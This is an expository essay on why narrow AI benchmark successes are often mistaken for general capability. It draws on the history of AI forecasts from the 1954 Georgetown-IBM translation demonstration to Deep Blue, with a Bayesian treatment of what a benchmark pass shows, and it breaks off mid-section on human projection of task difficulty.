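# How narrow benchmark successes are mistaken for general capability in AI forecasts

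## The inference from narrow success to general capability

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on test results, usually from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A high score shows that a system did well on those tasks, but observers often infer that the system is broadly capable, or that its successors soon will be.

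In 2018, for example, CNN Business ran the headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". Headlines like this were based on benchmarks such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which consists of questions about short passages of text. In its original version, every answer was a run of words from the passage. The best systems did outscore the human comparison group on this and several similar benchmarks. But in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) pointed out that the group typically consisted of workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and that the benchmarks tested only very limited versions of the abilities they were named after. Many of them also allowed a system to find correct answers through statistical patterns in the data, without the skill the designers meant to test.

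A narrow success is a strong result on one task or one kind of task. General capability is the ability to do well on a wide range of tasks, including kinds that nobody built or tuned the system for. The variety of tasks matters more than their number. A pocket calculator can solve a nearly infinite number of problems, as Roitblat (2025) notes in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, but they are all calculations.

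AI systems can succeed at narrow tasks for a long time without becoming generally capable. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a "narrow and general dilemma" in which many AI systems get excellent results on specific tasks but cannot match the breadth of problems humans solve. It also raises the question of whether a system that excels at one problem is more or less intelligent than one that does well on many. A forecaster need not answer that question, but has to know whether a given test result is evidence of excelling at one problem or of doing well on many.

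### The four steps

Suppose someone concludes from the reading result that machines will soon take over the work of paralegals and others who read for a living. That conclusion depends on four separate inferences.

Forecasters infer a general skill from a narrow result when they treat a high score on a reading dataset as reading comprehension. They assume that the questions are a fair sample of what reading involves, and that a system without the skill could not have scored as well. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

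The next step in the argument is to infer many skills from one. A person who can answer questions about a contract can usually also summarise it, explain it to a client and notice that a page is missing. The inference depends on abilities occurring together in a machine as they do in a person, which is an empirical question. Some researchers doubt that intelligence forms a single scale.

The word "soon" adds an extrapolation from the present to the future. To extrapolate is to extend a pattern beyond the observed cases, whether to later dates or to new kinds of task. Extrapolating to later dates is the most familiar form, and here it assumes that whatever drove past gains will keep producing gains and that no new kind of obstacle will arise.

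The last step in the inference is from test tasks to real work. Roitblat distinguishes between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem has a known starting state, a fixed set of permitted moves and a definite way to check whether a solution is correct. Chess, Go and a reading test with an answer key are all well-structured. Much office work is ill-structured, because somebody first has to decide what the problem is, and there may be no agreed way to tell whether the answer was right. Anyone who takes this last step assumes that the difference does not matter much, or that people will go on structuring the problems.

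Any of the steps can hold while another fails. With chess programs, the step from score to skill is about as safe as possible, since a program that beats strong players does play chess well. The step from one skill to many fails, because the program can do nothing else. Forecasts about self-driving cars were wrong about timing. Mitchell collects several that named 2020 as the year the cars would arrive, along with Elon Musk's 2019 promise of over a million fully self-driving cars within a year. None had come true by mid-2021.

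A forecast that needs all four steps is also less likely to hold than any single step. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, all four hold about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80% is only an illustration, but few people who find each step plausible would guess that the combined chance is below one half.

### The first-step fallacy

Objections to this kind of reasoning are almost as old as AI research. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher, mathematician and linguist, organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952, but by the end of the decade he had turned against the field's main goal. Bar-Hillel (1959) called fully automatic, high-quality translation "just a dream which will not come true in the foreseeable future". He complained that researchers had fooled themselves and their sponsors into waiting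 for it when they could have settled for partly automated systems whose principles they already understood.

Bar-Hillel (1960) explained why people had mistakenly thought a working translation system was "just around the corner". Researchers had solved many problems fairly easily, and an expert reader could often make good use of the machines' output. Few people saw how far that output still was from a proper translation.

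He had a specific reason to think that more of the same work would not close the gap. In the sentence "The box is in the pen", "pen" could mean a writing instrument or a small enclosure for a child. A reader chooses the enclosure because boxes do not fit inside writing instruments, a fact that a grammar and a dictionary do not supply. The argument shows that a reader needs knowledge from outside language to work out what a word means, and, as Macklovitch (1995) noted, it does not really concern translation. If the problems that researchers had solved quickly did not require such knowledge, their early speed was a poor guide to how long the rest would take.

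Bar-Hillel later generalised the point and called it the fallacy of the first step. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he held that getting a machine to do a task badly is usually much easier than getting it from there to doing the task correctly. People who see a computer do something new, even poorly, tend to assume that it only needs time to do it well.

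In a talk in October 1967, Bar-Hillel used chess as an example. If a computer plays the first six or seven moves well, he said, nobody can conclude that it will play the rest of the game well. But the day before, Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had told the same audience that a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt now played like a talented player with at least two years' experience, and Bar-Hillel conceded in his talk that he seemed to have been wrong. He later went to MIT and played the program himself. It made standard opening moves, each within about a second. At move ten, he deliberately played something no expert would recommend. The program took about a minute and a half to reply, and its reply was so bad that he was clearly going to win.

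One game is weak evidence about a program, but it does show how the mistaken inference arises. A program can play a standard opening well by using stored knowledge of openings, and its good play is then little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar position. Bar-Hillel was right that seven good moves did not show that a program could play chess, but his admirers tend to overlook that the moves also did not show that programs never would. Chess programs kept improving, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

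The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus strengthened the idea. In a 2012 account quoted by Mitchell, he described the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" with AI at the end of it, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert wrote that someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing. He thought the obstacle was common sense, the everyday background knowledge needed to understand the sentence about the pen.

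Bar-Hillel's general claim is that the remaining distance is longer than it looks, which means a forecaster should push the date back. Dreyfus claims that the methods will not reach the goal at all, in which case the forecaster should stop counting the progress as evidence. Dreyfus's claim needs much more support. The monkey comparison persuades because everyone already knows that trees end far short of the moon. Nobody had comparable knowledge about AI in advance, so the comparison illustrates Dreyfus's conclusion without giving a reason for it. His actual reason was the problem of common sense, and that argument depends on whether the same methods, carried further, can deal with it.

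More recently, Bergstrom and West have used the term differently. *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson in their online course on large language models (programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more of it), defines it as the idea that surprising progress in the recent past makes even greater progress in the near future inevitable. The lesson opens with a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI systems would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Bergstrom and West answer such forecasts with a list of obstacles: rare situations that do not appear in training data, a shortage of human-written text, and the decline in quality when developers train models on the output of earlier models.

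Listing obstacles is the right way to use the objection, because it gives the other side something to check. But a list of obstacles is also a forecast, and it can be wrong. Bergstrom and West mocked the assurance that language models "can't do math yet" but would only get better. The optimists have done well on math so far. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each reported that one of their language models had achieved a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. That score may not show general mathematical ability, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models cannot do math.

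### Mitchell's continuum argument and the reply to it

Mitchell's 2021 paper lists four fallacies that lead to overconfident predictions about AI, the first of which is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop at which she spoke, describes this fallacy as the belief that progress in a particular domain of AI is ultimately progress towards AI that works in every domain. Mitchell cites IBM, which described its question-answering system Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems", and commentators who called OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a "step toward general intelligence".

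Mitchell spends only three short paragraphs on this fallacy, and most of her support for calling it a fallacy is elsewhere in the paper. She describes how periods of confidence in AI have repeatedly ended in disappointment. She also notes that the systems of the time made unpredictable errors when a situation differed from their training data, often because they had learned a shortcut instead of the intended concept. She does not claim that current methods must fail. She describes it as a matter of debate whether larger networks and more data could produce understanding, or whether something more fundamental is missing.

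The usual reply is that GPT-3 does not belong on the list because its performance is hard to describe as success on one kind of task. Deep Blue could only play chess, while GPT-3 could attempt translation, simple arithmetic or question answering after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Researchers call this few-shot learning.

*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* accepts that the first-step fallacy is real but argues that "GPT-3 is kinda general". If chess represents 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 represents 1%, then GPT-3 is closer to 100% than to chess, counting in orders of magnitude. The arithmetic is correct, since 1% is a factor of 100 from the top and a factor of 1,000 from chess. On a linear scale, however, GPT-3 is much closer to chess. The argument gives no reason to prefer either scale, and the percentages are guesses. The calculation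 also assumes that chess, GPT-3 and general intelligence lie on a single line, which is the assumption Mitchell disputes.

The same review makes a better argument from games. It argues that after AI succeeded at chess, other tasks in the same class followed with modest changes. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved quickly from AlphaGo, which played Go, to MuZero, which learned several different games. This is evidence of a continuum, but only within that class of tasks. Mitchell, following the psychologist Gary Marcus, gives the example of charades, which people find easy but which requires acting, language and a grasp of what others are thinking. Progress from Go to chess gives little reason to expect progress at charades.

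The reply is the stronger argument about GPT-3. Few-shot learning was a step towards generality in the sense that one system could now do many kinds of task without separate training for each. Anyone who inferred wider ability from it had already seen some breadth, which observers of Deep Blue had not. It remained unclear how far that breadth reached and whether the next model would extend it. Mitchell's general point still holds that progress in one domain does not count as progress towards general capability until someone shows a connection, but for GPT-3 such a connection could be shown.

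### Why a pass does not prove general capability

Stripped of its subject, the inference has this form:

- If a system has general capability, it will pass the test.
- The system passed the test.
- Therefore the system has general capability.

Inferring general capability from success on a benchmark is an example of affirming the consequent, an invalid form of argument because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Roitblat bases his case against benchmarks on this fallacy. He argues that a correct answer does not reveal the method that produced it. A system may have used a test-general method, which would also work on other problems, or a test-specific one, which works only on that test.

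A puzzle he discusses shows the difference. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chequerboard of 64 squares, and the task is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62. A fast computer could find out by trying every arrangement. The answer also follows from the colours of the squares. Each domino must cover one square of each colour, but the missing corners had the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work. Both methods give the answer "no" and would pass a test on this board. On a larger board, the search has to start again with far more arrangements to try, while the colour argument gives the answer at once.

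Sometimes people supply the test-specific method without meaning to. Bongard problems show two groups of six simple drawings and ask what feature the first group shares and the second lacks. The feature can be almost anything, so the problems seem to require open-ended thought. Roitblat describes a researcher, Kharagorgiev, who got a neural network to solve a version of them in 2018. Kharagorgiev first trained it on a million images he had built from 24 basic drawing units. He also changed the question, so that the system only had to choose which of two images belonged with the first group. The system did passably. In Roitblat's view, most of the intelligence was Kharagorgiev's, because he had turned an open problem into a closed one.

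Roitblat goes too far, however, when he writes that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring general intelligence from correct answers. The inference is deductively invalid, but so is nearly every inference from an observation to its cause. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash commits the same fallacy if she claims certainty, but she can reasonably claim a high probability. To do so, she needs to know how often people without measles get such a rash.

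### The same inference as a matter of probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts this into numbers. Call a system "broad" if it has general capability and "narrow" if it does not. Then

P(broad | pass) = P(pass | broad) × P(broad) ÷ [P(pass | broad) × P(broad) + P(pass | narrow) × P(narrow)]

where the upright bar means "given". P(broad) is the prior, the probability before the test. The result on the left is the posterior, the probability after it.

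Suppose the prior probability that a system is broad is 10%, and a broad system passes 90% of the time. Among 1,000 systems, 100 are broad and 90 of those pass. The share of passing systems that are broad then depends on how often the 900 narrow ones pass. If they pass 60% of the time, 540 pass, and broad systems make up 90 of 630 passes, or about 14%. If they pass only 5% of the time, 45 pass, and broad systems make up 90 of 135 passes, or about 67%.

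| How often narrow systems pass | Probability that a system which passed is broad |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 0% | 100% |

In the top row, narrow and broad systems pass equally often, so the posterior equals the prior. The deduction works only in the bottom row, which assumes that no narrow system could pass. People have often made that assumption about a particular test without stating it. Roitblat recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence. If so, a winning program would have been proof of general intelligence. But the programs that succeeded searched a tree of moves and counter-moves, so the chance of a narrow system passing had never been zero.

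Failing is also informative. A system that fails has about a 3% probability of being broad in the first worked case and about 1% in the second. The probability is not zero because a broad system fails one time in ten.

The prior also matters, and optimists and sceptics differ on it most often, so they can disagree about what a pass means even when they agree on everything about the benchmark. With a prior of 1% instead of 10%, a pass on even the demanding test, which narrow systems pass only 5% of the time, gives a posterior of about 15%.

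Passing a second test adds evidence of breadth unless the same shortcut works on both. If narrow systems that pass the first test are no more likely than other narrow systems to pass the second, a system that passes two tests of the demanding kind has about a 97% probability of being broad. With two easy tests, which narrow systems pass 60% of the time, the probability is only 20%. Roitblat's claim that no set of benchmarks can demonstrate generality is right if "demonstrate" means prove, but a varied set can still make generality very probable.

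Narrow systems become more likely to pass a benchmark as it ages. Roitblat notes that once the questions are public, they are likely to end up in the training data of later models, which can then reproduce answers they have seen. Researchers also target the benchmark itself. *On the universal definition of intelligence* observes that AI research has narrowed towards predicting specific benchmarks at the expense of more general capabilities. A score that is good evidence of general capability in the year of a benchmark's release can therefore be poor evidence three years later.

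The calculation is useful because it shows what the disagreement is about, although real systems do not divide neatly into broad and narrow and nobody knows these percentages precisely. Extrapolating from a narrow success is a fallacy only when someone takes the steps for granted; with evidence for each step, it is ordinary inductive reasoning, which can be strong or weak and can turn out wrong. Bar-Hillel's tenth move against Greenblatt's program provided a small piece of such evidence, because he chose a position in which a program that only knew its openings would probably fail and a good player would not.

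## Early demonstrations taken for first steps, 1954 to 1997

### The Georgetown-IBM translation demonstration

In 1960, Bar-Hillel complained that people thought a working translation system was "just around the corner". They had been reading this in newspapers for six years. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed the words, and the machine printed a translation almost at once. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), on the front page of the New York Times, reported that the machine turned brief statements about politics, law, chemistry and military affairs into good English "without human intervention".

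In *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, Hutchins (2004) reconstructed how the translation system worked from the developers' own accounts. The dictionary held only 250 word stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. The program used just six rules to choose between the equivalents and to determine whether to swap the order of neighbouring words. For example, the dictionary listed "coal" and "angle" for the stem *ugl-*. The program checked the ending and printed "angle" if it was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. This is a sound way to tell the two Russian words apart, but it doesn't require understanding what the sentence is about.

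Léon Dostert, who led the work at Georgetown, told the Christian Science Monitor that in "five, perhaps three, years" machine translation might well be "an accomplished fact" in important areas of several languages. The New York Herald Tribune reported a forecast that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, although Hutchins cautions that the wording may not be Dostert's. The demonstration had used six rules for 250 items, a ratio that would require 480 rules for 20,000 words. The forecast therefore assumed that each rule would cover more of the language as the system grew. Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin also told Plumb that Russian was so difficult that a system able to translate it could handle anything.

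Many of the rules and codes fit only the sample. The demonstration used just over 60 sentences, most of them variations on a few patterns from organic chemistry, such as "They obtain iron out of ore". None was a question, a negative or a compound sentence. Russian has no words for "the" and "a", and Garvin largely avoided having to insert them by choosing sentences that needed few. The developers wrote dictionary entries and codes specifically for the 20 or so sentences on other topics, which impressed the journalists most. When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

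In 1964, the US agencies funding machine translation research commissioned an independent review from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In the chapter *The Present State of Machine Translation*, ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in immediate prospect. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. In a test with physics texts that the committee cited, people who read uncorrected machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower, and had 29% lower comprehension, than people who read a human translation.

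The committee then printed some of the 1954 sentences beside recent machine output and pointed out that the older ones were more readable. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw, because it sets general systems working on unprepared text against a system built for a restricted set of sentences. He is right that it was unfair to the later systems. But newspaper readers in 1954 had also overlooked the restriction. They took the quality of the English as a sign of how close a general solution was, when the English was good because the range was so narrow. The results were not evidence of much general translating ability, so there was little to project into the future.

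### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

The Georgetown forecasts reached the public through journalists, but Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, published theirs under their own names. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) prints a talk Simon gave to operations researchers in November 1957, and the blog Conversable Economist reproduces long extracts in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them. His broadest claim, which had no date, was that "in a visible future" machines would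 handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

Simon and Newell had more evidence than Dostert. With their colleague J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that discovered proofs of theorems. Simon also mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, and one that played a "pretty fair" game of checkers. He warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". In chess, he could report only that several computers had been programmed with the rudiments of the game.

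A chess expert quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* recalled that he had read about the program behind the chess prediction and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". The predicted win came in 1997, forty years after the talk and three decades later than Simon had forecast. The predictions about mathematics and music are harder to score, since people can disagree about which theorems are important and which music has aesthetic value.

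The undated claim depended on going from one skill to many, which Simon and Newell tried to do with their next program, the General Problem Solver. It used means-ends analysis, in which the program compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference between them and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something prevented the action, removing the obstacle became a subgoal. In the same way, a person who wants to be in another city might reason that a train would reduce the distance but requires a ticket, so the first step is to buy one. *This Could Be Important*, an online book with a chapter on Newell, describes these methods as rules of thumb that the developers took from how people solve problems.

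The method was general, but somebody had to describe each new kind of problem to the program, including the possible actions and the differences each action would reduce. Much of the difficulty in an ill-structured problem lies in producing that description. The program still set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade, according to the National Academies' *Allen Newell*. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) describes how Newell came to concentrate on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept these programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. It credits him and others with vast progress towards generality, though that progress took thirty years.

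### The perceptron

In July 1958, the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected a new machine would eventually be able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The machine was the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell. In the demonstration behind the report, a large IBM computer simulating the perceptron learned to tell left from right after about fifty attempts. A second Times article, on 13 July, was headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes the Mark I Perceptron as a room-sized grid of 400 light sensors for sorting images.

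A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after mistakes. However long it trains, it cannot learn some easy tasks, such as outputting "yes" only when exactly one of two sensors is lit.

- With neither sensor lit, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so *t* cannot be below 0.
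- With one sensor lit, the answer must be "yes", so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*.
- With both lit, the total *a* + *b* is then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron wrongly answers "yes".

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published proofs of limits like this one in a 1969 book. A leading AI textbook, quoted in Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), links their book to a collapse in neural network funding, which "soon dwindled to almost nothing".

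The Navy's reported forecast was the boldest of the period and had the least evidence behind it. The perceptron did learn the demonstration's simple task, telling left from right, so it was reasonable to infer that skill from its score. But its success gave no reason to expect that the same machine would talk or become conscious.

Many people then made a similar mistake in the opposite direction, treating proofs about simple perceptrons as if they applied to all neural networks. A network with one more layer can solve the two-sensor task. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who studied the dispute without judging either side, reported the common argument that Rosenblatt's exaggerated claims provoked the reaction against him (Olazaran 1993). In a later paper, he traced the official conclusion that researchers had to abandon neural networks to the growing authority of the rival approach, which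 built programs from explicit symbols and rules. Neural networks revived in the late 1980s, and today's language models are neural networks with many layers. The 1958 forecast was unjustified when the Times printed it, but the method lasted much longer than readers of the 1969 book tended to expect.

### SHRDLU and the toy worlds

Pierce warned in a statement at the front of ALPAC's report that work with "miniature models of language" had "proved seriously deceptive". Soon afterwards, between 1968 and 1970, Terry Winograd, a graduate student at MIT, wrote the best-known such model, SHRDLU. The program held typed conversations in English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A user could tell it to pick up a block, refer to the block as "it" in the next sentence and then ask why the program had moved something else out of the way.

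Unlike Dostert or Simon, Winograd did not become known for a dated forecast, and the optimism was less specific. Muehlhauser quotes an account of Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974. He found it in "explosive growth", and general-purpose intelligence seemed close. By the time he joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

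One reason is combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. If we count only which block stands on which, three blocks have 13 possible arrangements: one with all three on the table, six with a stack of two beside the third (three choices for the bottom block and two for the top), and six with all three in one stack. Five blocks have 501, and ten have about 59 million. A program that plans by checking each arrangement can do very well with three blocks and be useless with ten, and a table with ten blocks is still far simpler than a kitchen. A 1982 article in Fortune, which Muehlhauser also quotes, used the term "first-step fallacy" and said that people who tried to take the next step usually ran into this explosion.

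Programmers can avoid most of the checking with rules of thumb that exclude hopeless options, as people do without noticing. But good rules of thumb depend on knowledge of the situation, and toy worlds were also misleading because programmers could supply all of that knowledge. Winograd could give SHRDLU every relevant fact about its table, but nobody could list every relevant fact about an office or a street. Bar-Hillel had made the same point with his example of the box in the pen. SHRDLU had real skill within its world, so the inference failed at a later stage than it had for the Georgetown system, in moving from that skill to other skills and to real work.

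### Deep Blue

Chess has fixed rules and complete information, like a toy world, but it is hard enough that mastering it looked like proof of general intelligence. According to a 1983 account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, quoted by Muehlhauser, the first AI researchers were convinced that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. They thought they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other tasks, so whoever understood great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". Newell, Shaw and Simon likewise described work on chess programs as a sign of progress towards "complex and intelligent mechanisms".

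This was a prediction about how a machine would win. Searching every possible game was impractical. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's gives Claude Shannon's estimate that perfect play by exhaustive search would require examining 10<sup>120</sup> games, more than the number of atoms in the known universe. It seemed to follow that a winning program would have to understand chess roughly as a grandmaster does. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match without exhaustive search or human understanding. Its special-purpose chips examined around 200 million positions per second, and it stopped its search well before the end of the game and estimated who was ahead.

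Monty Newborn, who had organised computer chess tournaments for years, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013) that for him, as a scientist, Kasparov's loss was "the end of the experiment". Deep Blue did everything the early researchers had asked of a chess machine, but, as with other chess programs, this one skill did not lead to many. Feigenbaum and McCorduck mention that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play mediocre chess, which could have raised doubts much earlier.

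### The quotation attributed to Minsky

Lists of failed AI predictions often include one from the 20 November 1970 issue of Life magazine. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in "three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". According to the histories Muehlhauser collected, Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up".

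Darrach's article gives other reasons for doubt. He misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot the article was about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months at a time, though it could barely manage straight corridors. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent much time with Darrach, said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky's later recollection is also inconclusive. He remembered thinking at the time that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing such a range is from 1981.

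Forecasters can cite Minsky's 1967 book as an example of his optimism. He wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The forecast was bold, but it allowed decades rather than years, and nobody disputes that he made it.

Muehlhauser also questions the usual reading of Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing "any work that a man can do". Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. This context softens his forecast about employment more than his claim about what machines would be able to do, which remains strong. In economics, people can have a comparative advantage at a task even if machines do it better, as long as the machines' lead is greater at other tasks.

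### How common the overconfidence was

Famous cases cannot show how often AI researchers were overconfident; that requires a systematic collection of predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 95 predictions that gave a date for the arrival of AI. They compared experts with non-experts, and newer predictions with older ones that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. They reported that experts' predictions contradicted one another considerably and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

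The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person had reached their prediction, in which "expert authority" was one option. As a result, several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another. Both men acknowledged the error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by group. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

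| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups do look different. AGI researchers gave a date 10 to 25 years away twice as often as other AI researchers did, probably in part because people who expect AGI soon are more inclined to work on it. The preference for such dates survived the correction in every group except "others". It is a reason to distrust these dates, since people gave them decades ago and were wrong, but it does not show that the next forecast of twenty years will be wrong.

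The sample itself is biased. Muehlhauser examined a version of the collection with 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's series of interviews. Only five came from the early AI scientists. Most early AI publications gave no timeline, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

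Muehlhauser concluded that the hype was real, that it peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. The earliest survey he found, from 1972, covers 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. Some of the early confidence had faded by then, so the survey may understate the optimism of the 1960s. But the 1960s had doubters too, including Pierce. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy, another founder of the field, told him that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce, who had just said that he was no expert on computers, replied that he was "not at all converted". His committee published its assessment of machine translation five years later.

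Muehlhauser thinks that, as an outsider at the time, he might well have shared the optimism if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have come closer to the views of Pierce and Shannon, especially if he had read Dreyfus's 1965 critique. He cannot be sure, because he can't read that critique without knowing what happened next.

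### What the famous failures can and cannot show

People retell the stories of the Georgetown demonstration and the perceptron because they ended in disappointment. The stories can therefore help us study how forecasts go wrong, but not estimate how often they do. If 200 demonstrations had prompted broad forecasts, a writer could fill a chapter with five famous failures whether 20 or 180 of the forecasts had failed. Finding the true rate would require a list of forecasts chosen without regard to their outcomes, and even then many would be too vague to score. Muehlhauser (2019) ran into this problem in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* when he tried to study the record of long-range forecasts in general.

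People who retell this history also tend to repeat the most extravagant claims, including some that nobody made. The Life quotation is more memorable than Minsky's own sentence from 1967, and accounts that quote either one rarely mention Pierce's and Shannon's doubts.

Lists of fallacies leave out the early demonstrations that did turn out to be first steps. In 1954, Neil Macdonald, who wrote one of the more sober reports on the Georgetown demonstration, called its 250 words and six rules "simply a 'Kitty Hawk' flight", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew a powered aeroplane. He meant it as a caution, since a vast amount of work remained. But the Wrights' short flight was a first step, and within a few decades aeroplanes were crossing oceans. To find out whether the translation system was a first step of that kind, an observer in 1954 could have asked for a translation of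 a sentence that Garvin had not prepared.

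## Why people infer broad ability from one result

The newspaper readers who took the Georgetown-IBM translations as a sign of wider ability used a rule that works well for people. Someone who can translate a Russian sentence about organic chemistry can almost certainly translate one about the weather. Examiners and employers rely on the same rule when they test a few difficult skills and assume the easier ones.

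Suppose a strong student answers 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, while a weak student answers 60% and 10% correctly. The strong student is six times as likely to get a hard question right, but only about 1.6 times as likely to get an easy one right. The weak student is eight times as likely to get an easy question wrong, but only about twice as likely to get a hard one wrong. An examiner who doesn't know which student she is testing therefore learns most from a success on a hard question or a failure on an easy one.

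Many standardised tests use item response theory, a family of statistical models that place people on a scale of ability and questions on a scale of difficulty. The usual formulas have the same property as the example. They also assume that everyone finds the same questions hard. This is reasonable for people, who have similar brains and often similar schooling, but a machine may find different questions hard.

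### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at checkers, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox, and he explained it by evolution. He argued that our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to evolve perception and movement, so we do both without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent and takes conscious effort, so we overestimate how difficult it is in general.

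AI systems still fail at some tasks that people find easy while doing well on harder ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the 2026 AI Index, an annual Stanford University survey, for the finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, while scores on software benchmarks have risen sharply. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) note in *Human Learning about AI* that OpenAI's ChatGPT passed an MBA course in operations management but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry".

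The pattern Moravec described is a tendency with exceptions, since many tasks are easy for both people and machines. If the order of difficulty were exactly reversed, observers could infer that the tasks hardest for people were the easiest for machines. Inferring machine ability is harder when human difficulty gives no information about machine difficulty, as Dreyfuss and Raux found on one set of math questions.

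### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux call the habit "human projection". In their model, a person's estimate of how hard a task is for an AI system is a weighted average:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At λ = 0 the person judges the system correctly, and at λ = 1 they judge it as if it were human.

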